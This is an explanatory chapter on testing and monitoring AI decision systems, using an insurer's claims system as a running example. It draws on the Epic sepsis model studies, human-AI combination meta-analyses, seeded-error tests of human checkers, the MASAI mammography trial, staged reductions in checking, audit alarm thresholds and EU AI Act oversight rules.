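The disagreement about the sepsis model was also partly about reference answers. Epic used billing codes to identify cases and treated the moment when clinicians intervened as the start of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. He added that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. A hospital wants warnings about cases its staff would otherwise miss, so the Michigan definition seems closer to what it needs.

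A system's outputs can influence the reference answers used to check them. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model while clinicians were receiving its alerts. Their definition of sepsis depended partly on whether clinicians had ordered antibiotics and cultures, so an alert could prompt orders that helped it count as correct. The researchers acknowledge this problem, although the rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the new version was introduced.

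The insurer would run the same risk if it used the handlers' final decisions as reference answers, because any wrong recommendation a handler had accepted would count as correct. A better source is an expert who assesses each claim without seeing the recommendation. When the expert and the system disagree, a second expert should assess the claim, since the first may be mistaken. The insurer should also review a sample of the claims on which they agree, because the system may have learned the same mistakes the insurer's experts make.

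### What does a model update do to earlier evidence?

Epic's second version was a different type of model from the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues compared the two using 227,091 hospital visits across four US health systems. The second version was better at all four, with AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first.

Even an update that improves a model can make old settings unsuitable. Hospitals in the studies that Patel and colleagues reviewed had set the first version to alert from a score of 5, 6 or 8 out of 100. The four health systems would need thresholds from 14 to 37 to identify 60% of sepsis cases with the second version. A hospital that kept its old threshold of 6 after the update would receive many more alerts, most of them false. A hospital that needed a threshold of 14 but copied another hospital's threshold of 37 could miss cases.

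The insurer's 299 correct outputs are therefore evidence about the version that produced them. After an update, the insurer can run the same claims through the new version. It already has the right answers, which take the most work to establish. If the new version also gets all 299 right, the upper bound on its error rate is again 1%, as long as the claims still resemble current ones and nobody has used them to train or choose the new version. That last condition becomes harder to meet each time the insurer uses the results to decide between versions.

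Anyone who can't repeat the test has to decide how much the old results still count. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers this problem for self-driving cars that move into new conditions. Treating the old evidence as if nothing had changed can lead to overconfidence, while discarding it wastes information and makes testing more expensive. The paper uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which the tester states only a few beliefs they can defend and the calculation uses the least favourable case consistent with them.

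Suppose that, because of the old results and a description of the update, the manager is 90% sure that the new version's error rate is at most 0.1%. The least favourable assumption is that the rate is exactly 0.1% if the manager is right, and only just above 1% if not. After *n* correct outputs from the new version, the odds that the rate is above 1% are:

(0.1 / 0.9) × (0.99 / 0.999)^*n*

To be at least 95% sure that the rate is no higher than 1%, the manager needs these odds to fall to 1 to 19, which takes 83 correct outputs. A test that ignores the old evidence takes 299, though the two aren't strictly comparable because the 95% here is the manager's own degree of belief. A manager who starts only 50% sure needs 326, which is more than if the old evidence were ignored. The saving depends on the initial confidence, so an optimistic manager could reduce the testing by claiming to be surer.

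Developers sometimes change online systems without much notice, so the insurer should keep checking a random sample after it relaxes routine checking. If an expert reviews 20 claims a week and an update raises the error rate to 5%, the expert has a 64% chance of finding at least one error in the first week and an 87% chance within two. The expert would take far longer to notice a rise from 0.5% to 1%.

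### Failures too rare to test for

For some failures, no practical number of tests is enough. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that the requirements for the most critical software often lie near or beyond the limits of the state of the art, and noted that its makers usually don't rigorously demonstrate that it meets them. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that the work responded to requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours for some safety-critical systems. By the zero-failure formula, supporting such a claim would take about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one copy of the software.

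Kalra and Paddock made a similar calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to safety* (2016). Deaths are so rare per mile that showing a car to be safe could take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. Existing test fleets would need decades or even centuries to drive that far. They concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

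One response is to count a more common event. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. From Kalra and Paddock's graph, he estimated that a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. A fleet of 100 cars could drive that far in a year. Seat belts and air bags would still prevent many crashes from becoming fatal, whoever was driving. Counting crashes makes testing feasible, but conclusions about deaths then depend on automated cars' crashes being no more severe than those of human drivers. An insurer could count every policy date that its system misreads, even if the final recommendation is correct.

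A second response is to combine testing with other evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applied conservative Bayesian inference to self-driving cars and found that prior knowledge can help substantially if the design gives strong reasons to expect safety before road tests begin. The researchers also note that machine learning rules out most established methods of gaining such assurance. The approach therefore helps least where a system's internal workings are hardest to verify. One of the researchers who re-examined Kalra and Paddock's problem in this way later wrote in a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that strong claims remain hard to prove.

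Safety engineers often set out such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that connects a claim about a system to the tests, design features and procedures that support it. Its main advantage is that some features remove the need to test for a failure directly. Suppose the insurer wants fewer than one in 16,000 emergency customers to be wrongly refused treatment. Showing this by testing the AI alone would take nearly 48,000 emergency claims. The insurer could instead add a simple rule, separate from the AI, that recognises emergency claims and sends them to a handler before any refusal.

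A patient would then receive a wrong refusal without human review only if the rule missed the claim and the AI also got it wrong. If both work correctly on 400 emergency claims, each has a failure rate of at most 0.75%. Multiplying the two gives about one in 18,000, which meets the target with less than a hundredth of the testing. (Each bound has 95% confidence, so the two together have at least 90%.)

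The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent, but a badly scanned form or an unusual diagnosis could cause both the rule and the AI to fail. In the worst case, the AI gets every claim that the rule misses wrong, and the bound is 0.75%, or about one in 130. The insurer could look for shared causes by testing both on difficult claims, such as poor scans and emergencies described in unusual words.

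## What must be tested about the operator and the AI together?

A handler who checks an AI system's recommendations is a second safeguard, like the separate rule for emergency claims, but she may get the same claims wrong as the system does. Even if the insurer knows that the system is right on 95% of claims and that the handler is right on 90% when she works alone, it does not know how accurate they will be together. That depends on how often she catches the system's errors and how often she overrules it when it is right.

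### How a good system and a good handler can make a poor pair

Suppose each claim has only two possible decisions, pay or refuse, so that overruling a wrong recommendation always gives the right decision. The pair's error rate is then:

pair's error rate = system's error rate × share of errors she misses + system's accuracy × share of correct recommendations she overrules

If the system is wrong on 5% of claims, and the handler catches 60% of its errors but overrules 3% of its correct recommendations, the result is:

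0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0485

The pair is wrong on 4.85% of claims, hardly better than the system alone. If an update lowers the system's error rate to 2% and the handler works as before, the pair's error rate falls only to 3.7%, almost twice the system's own. A handler who works this way reduces errors only if the system is wrong on more than about 4.8% of claims.

Testing the system and the handler separately would not show how many of the system's errors she catches. She might catch most of them if they tend to err on different claims, but few if both misread the same policy clause. Operators also differ in skill. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations on AI in breast imaging, reports that one system working alone outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists, so it would be the stronger partner for some radiologists and the weaker one for others.

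### What experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone, with a standardised effect size of 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, with an effect size of −0.23 (95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

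The result depended strongly on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). One of the experiments found both patterns with the same design and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
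| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A second possible reason, based on the formula above, is that a more accurate AI leaves people fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to overrule by mistake.

The type of task mattered too. Combinations showed a loss on decisions between fixed options (−0.27) and an apparent gain on tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image (0.19). The gain on creative tasks rests on only 34 effect sizes and could be zero, but the difference between the two types of task was significant. The claims handler's work involves decisions between fixed options.

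Comparing the combinations with the better of the two is slightly biased against the combinations. Suppose people and AI are both right 80% of the time and a study measures each on 50 separate cases. One will usually score higher by chance, and the higher score will average about 83%. A combination that is also right 80% of the time would then seem about three points worse. This bias matters little when one side is clearly better, as the AI was with hotel reviews.

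The same researchers have since built a system of AI agents that finds new studies and adds them to the analysis. The update (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*) covers 420 papers on generative AI, with very little overlap with the earlier set. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although these comparisons are exploratory. AI agents also extracted the data, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

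Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes in the update came with a measurement of the AI alone. The others, more than nine in ten, can't show whether the human improved on the AI's own work. Results also varied widely between experiments in both analyses, so the averages are a poor forecast of what the insurer will find with its own handlers and system, though they do give it a reason to test them.

### The comparison an insurer needs

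The insurer needs to measure how well the handlers perform alone, how well the system performs alone, and how well the handlers perform when using the system, all on comparable claims. Comparing the handlers using the system with the handlers alone shows whether the system helps, and comparing them with the system alone shows whether the handlers' checking helps. If the law or the insurer's own policy requires a person to decide, the system can't replace the handlers, but the second comparison can still show that they overrule it too often. Testing the system alone takes little extra work, because it can process the same claims in the background.

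A computer should randomly select which claims a handler assesses with the system. If the handler chooses, she may use it mostly for simple claims, which would make it look better than it is, or withhold from the trial the tasks where it helps most, as some developers did in METR's second trial. Each handler should assess some claims with the system and some without it, so that differences in skill between handlers don't distort the comparison.

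The number of claims depends on the difference the insurer wants to detect. For two error rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and 80% power, each group needs roughly:

*n* ≈ 7.84 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

To detect a fall from 4% to 2%, the insurer needs about 1,140 claims in each group, and more if errors cluster within handlers.

The insurer should also write down its main outcome before the trial, which can measure several, such as wrong payments, wrong refusals, time and complaints. If the system has no effect and the insurer tests ten unrelated outcomes at the 5% level, it has a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference, and a manager choosing afterwards could report that one.

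A manager who wants to reduce checking needs to show only that errors won't rise by more than the insurer can accept, not that they will fall. Researchers call a trial that tests this a non-inferiority trial. It works like the equivalence test for stable trust, except that the limit, called the margin, applies only to a rise in errors.

### Seeded errors

The insurer can measure how many errors a handler catches by using seeded errors, which are wrong outputs that a tester inserts on purpose. It could, for example, hide 60 among 1,200 claims. Seeding saves time because, if the system is wrong on 1% of claims, she would otherwise have to review about 6,000 to see 60 errors, and an expert would have to check all 6,000 to find them.

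Suppose a handler catches 5 of 6 seeded errors, or 83%. The 95% interval for her true catch rate runs from about 36% to 99.6%, so she might miss most errors or almost none. A colleague who catches 3 of 6 has an interval from 12% to 88%, which overlaps most of hers, so a manager can't tell from six errors each which of them is the better checker. If the first handler instead catches 50 of 60, also 83%, her interval narrows to about 71% to 92%.

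The catch rate affects the decision about when to stop checking. The earlier threshold of 1.25% assumed that a handler catches 80% of errors. If she catches only 36%, each check prevents less than half as much loss, and the threshold rises to about 2.8%. The higher threshold does not make the system safer. At an error rate of 2.8%, about 1.8% of claims would still end in a wrong decision even if she checked every one, so the insurer would need a better way of checking.

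A test that plants errors among the AI's recommendations also needs correct recommendations, because an operator who rejects everything would catch every planted error. The correct recommendations show how often the operator overrules the AI when it is right.

Seeded errors should resemble the system's real ones. Testers who invent them may make them too easy to catch. For example, they might plant a payment on a policy that lapsed ten years ago, when the system's real mistakes involve a misread date. The best source is errors found in earlier audits.

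The frequency of seeded errors can also distort the result. Sixty errors in 1,200 claims is 5%, five times the rate a handler would normally see, and people who expect more errors may look harder for them. The pharmacists in the pill-recognition experiment also saw far more errors than the model usually makes, so their results may not apply to a normal working day. The insurer could spread its 60 seeded errors over several months of ordinary work. Handlers should know that such tests take place, but not which claims are included, and the software must correct each seeded recommendation before anyone is paid or refused.

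### A trial in breast cancer screening

The Swedish MASAI trial shows what is needed to justify less human checking with this kind of evidence. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram (a breast X-ray), because the second finds some cancers that the first misses. But many countries are short of breast radiologists, so the trial tested whether an AI system could decide which mammograms needed only one reader.

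Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, the AI system, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to read the image before looking at the marks. They could always overrule the system. Each of the 16 radiologists rolled a die before a session to decide which group's images to read.

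In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the first of three reports, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) analysed the first 80,000 women. Normal practice found about 5 cancers per 1,000 women, and the researchers could have stopped the trial if AI-supported screening had found only 3. It found 6.1, compared with 5.1 in the control group. That difference was not quite significant (*p* = 0.052), but the detection rate was above the safety limit, so the trial continued.

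The limit was generous, since it allowed detection to fall by 40%. If the rate had dropped to 3 per 1,000, about 80 cancers among the 40,000 women in the AI group would have gone unnoticed before the analysis. The researchers therefore also monitored the share of women whom radiologists called back for further tests. A fall below the usual 2.1% could have been an early sign that radiologists were missing cancers.

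Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the cancers found and the workload for all the women in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. The main result took longer because it concerned interval cancers, which are found between screenings or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published it in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

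| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers than double reading (95% interval 9% to 51%), with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Its rate of interval cancers was 0.88 times that of double reading (interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had set a margin of 20% more interval cancers, or a ratio of 1.2, which the AI group narrowly met because the upper end of its interval was 1.18.

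Some accounts went further, including Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), which says the trial achieved a 12% reduction in interval cancers. But the confidence interval for the ratio includes 1, so the reduction could be due to chance, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, calls it nonsignificant. The trial provides good evidence that interval cancers did not become much more common, but weak evidence that they became rarer.

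Radiologists often overruled the system. It flagged about 1% of examinations as extremely high risk, and radiologists had instructions to call these women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They called back only 39% of them. An insurer that copied the scheme with less skilled or more hurried checkers might not get the same result.

### What the trial does not justify

The MASAI trial had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show whether the system could work without radiologists. In the first 80,000 women, radiologists found only six cancers among about 30,000 examinations with scores of 1 to 7, but the trial did not test leaving those images unread. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, describes a different Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as standard reading (interval 0.93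 to 1.04). The review advises against averaging the results of the two studies because they addressed different questions.

Finding more cancers at screening also doesn't necessarily save more lives. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would not otherwise have come to light within the follow-up period. Some would probably have appeared at the next screening, when treatment is harder, and others might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least dangerous early-stage type, which is reassuring, but the trial has not measured deaths.

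The results come from one reading centre, one make of mammography machine, and one version of one AI system. Most of the radiologists were experienced, and only those with more than two years of practice could read images alone. A hospital with junior staff or a different system would need its own evidence.

The radiologists may also have changed during the trial. AI-supported screening found 20% more cancers than double reading among the first 80,000 women. The published totals imply an increase of about 57% among the remaining 26,000, if later records added no cancers to the first group. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to use the system and perhaps trusted it more. But nobody measured the radiologists' trust, and a difference this large between the two periods would arise by chance about one time in six. Lång and colleagues warn of the opposite risk, that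 good results could later lead to over-reliance.

### Extending reliance in stages

The insurer could reduce checking in stages, with conditions for entering each stage and for going back. The figures below are examples for routine claims and use the earlier costs. Other types of claim can be at other stages, and emergency claims might never leave the second stage.

| Stage | Conditions for entering | Reasons to go back |
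|---|---|---|
| 1. The system's outputs are recorded but unused | The insurer has set error limits for each type of claim | Errors exceed the limit, so the system returns to its developer |
| 2. Handlers check every output | An expert's audit rules out an error rate above 5% | The pair makes more errors than handlers alone |
| 3. Handlers check a random sample | The audit rules out an error rate above 1.25%, and a randomised comparison stays within its margin | An audit alarm, a severe error or an untested update |
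| 4. Handlers see only exceptions | A year at stage 3 without a confirmed alarm, and tests showing that the system refers difficult claims | As for stage 3, or an unexplained fall in referrals |

In the first stage, handlers decide without seeing the recommendations. The insurer learns how accurate the system is on current claims, and the system's mistakes harm nobody. But the insurer doesn't learn how handlers will respond to the recommendations.

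Breast screening offers a useful step between the first two stages. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a design from ScreenTrustCAD in which two radiologists read each image without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, a panel discussed the case even if neither radiologist had found anything. The AI could therefore prompt extra review of a case but could not reduce the review it received. The insurer could similarly send a claim to a second handler whenever the system disagrees with the first.

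In the second stage, handlers use the recommendations but still open every file. The insurer can run the randomised comparison and the seeded-error test while these checks are in place. It might require the lower end of the interval for handlers' catch rate to be above 70%. Catching 50 of 60 seeded errors would just meet that requirement. If handlers fall short, they need better training or clearer information before the insurer reduces the checks.

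The claims handler's manager wanted to move to the third stage after an hour. At this stage, handlers rely on most recommendations without opening the file, so the claims they check have to be sampled at random. If handlers choose which claims to check, they will see errors only where they already expect them.

In the fourth stage, the system or a separate rule decides which claims reach a handler. An error in that decision is hard to notice, because nobody looks at the claims that were not referred. The insurer should therefore keep auditing those claims and monitor referrals as the MASAI researchers monitored call-backs. If referrals fall from 10% of claims to 4% without a change in the claims, the system may have become more confident without becoming more accurate.

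### When should an audit raise the alarm?

Suppose the insurer reaches the third stage with an error rate of about 1%. Each month, an expert audits 100 randomly chosen outputs, and the insurer returns to full checking if four or more are wrong. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of four or more errors is about 2%, so false alarms are rare. If the rate has risen to 5%, the chance is about 74%. Other limits would give different results:

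| Alarm at | False alarm at 1% errors | Alarm at 2% errors | Alarm at 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more errors | 8% | 32% | 88% |
| 4 or more errors | 2% | 14% | 74% |
| 5 or more errors | 0.3% | 5% | 56% |

The chance of an alarm, true or false, grows with repeated audits. Under the four-error rule, an insurer whose system stays at a 1% error rate has about a 20% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If the error rate rises to 5%, the chance of an alarm within two audits is 93%. At 5,000 claims a month, though, the system would make about 250 errors each month until the alarm.

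The rule would miss a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2% in six months out of seven. Adding up results over several months would make the rise easier to detect. For example, 600 outputs would contain about 12 errors at a 2% error rate, compared with about 6 at 1%.

The insurer should decide in advance what happens after an alarm, because a busy manager will otherwise find reasons to ignore it. A sensible response is to immediately resume checking every output, then find out whether the errors have a common cause. If they all involve one new form, the insurer could keep checking claims that use it and relax checks on the rest after another audit.

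### What regulators require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to design the AI systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.14*, a compliance guide from The Art of Service, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

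Article 14 also mentions automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, explain that developers must enable overseers to be aware of it, and argue that the Act divides responsibility for it unevenly between developers and the organisations that use their systems. A handler can know about automation bias and still miss errors, and Article 14 doesn't set a share of errors that overseers must catch. A seeded-error test, unlike a training certificate, would give an organisation evidence of whether its oversight is effective.

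These requirements do not apply yet. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The list includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. That description doesn't mention claims decisions, so the insurer would need legal advice on whether its system is covered. In general, a system on the market before the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

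Sector regulators have their own rules, which can replace equivalent requirements in the AI Act under the political agreement on the amendment (De Smedt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus On AI*). In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration regulates medical AI, including Transpara. A manufacturer generally needs a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, unless the agency has already authorised a plan for that change. The plan has to describe the changes, how the manufacturer will test them, and their benefits and risks.

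### Are such trials too slow?

The MASAI trial's main result appeared almost five years after the first woman enrolled. Developers of AI models often release new versions every few months, so a system may be obsolete before its trial ends. Lång and colleagues acknowledge the problem of constantly updated algorithms.

Much of the delay came from waiting for interval cancers. Other results were available sooner, and the preliminary safety analysis was ready about 17 months after the trial began. An insurer can ask an expert and find out within days whether a decision was right. At 5,000 claims a month, it could complete the comparison of 1,140 claims per group in about two weeks, if its experts could assess that many.

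The insurer can also run each update as a trial, randomly assigning half the claims to the new version and keeping the old version for the rest. This delays the benefits of a better model for some claims, but limits the damage if the new one is worse.

Stored cases make retesting faster still. The MASAI researchers kept their mammograms so that they could run updated algorithms on them and compare the results with the known outcomes. This tests how the new version performs alone, but not how radiologists will respond to it. A more accurate version may make rarer and less obvious mistakes that people find harder to catch. A new round of seeded errors, based on the new version's own mistakes, would help test whether radiologists catch them.

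In the 2024 meta-analysis, AI helped people, but the combination generally performed worse than the better of the two alone. The same general pattern appeared in the 2026 update, which included newer systems. This supports testing the person and the AI together after each model update, though it doesn't show how a particular update will affect a particular team.

These replies are weaker for rare and severe errors. Two weeks of claims or a set of stored cases may not contain the mistake that matters, and a new version may arrive before anyone has seen enough of the old one. The insurer can then keep fully checking the claims where such errors could occur. Caution can also do harm. Screening found fewer of the cancers among women in MASAI's control group, though the researchers could only know that because they had run the trial.
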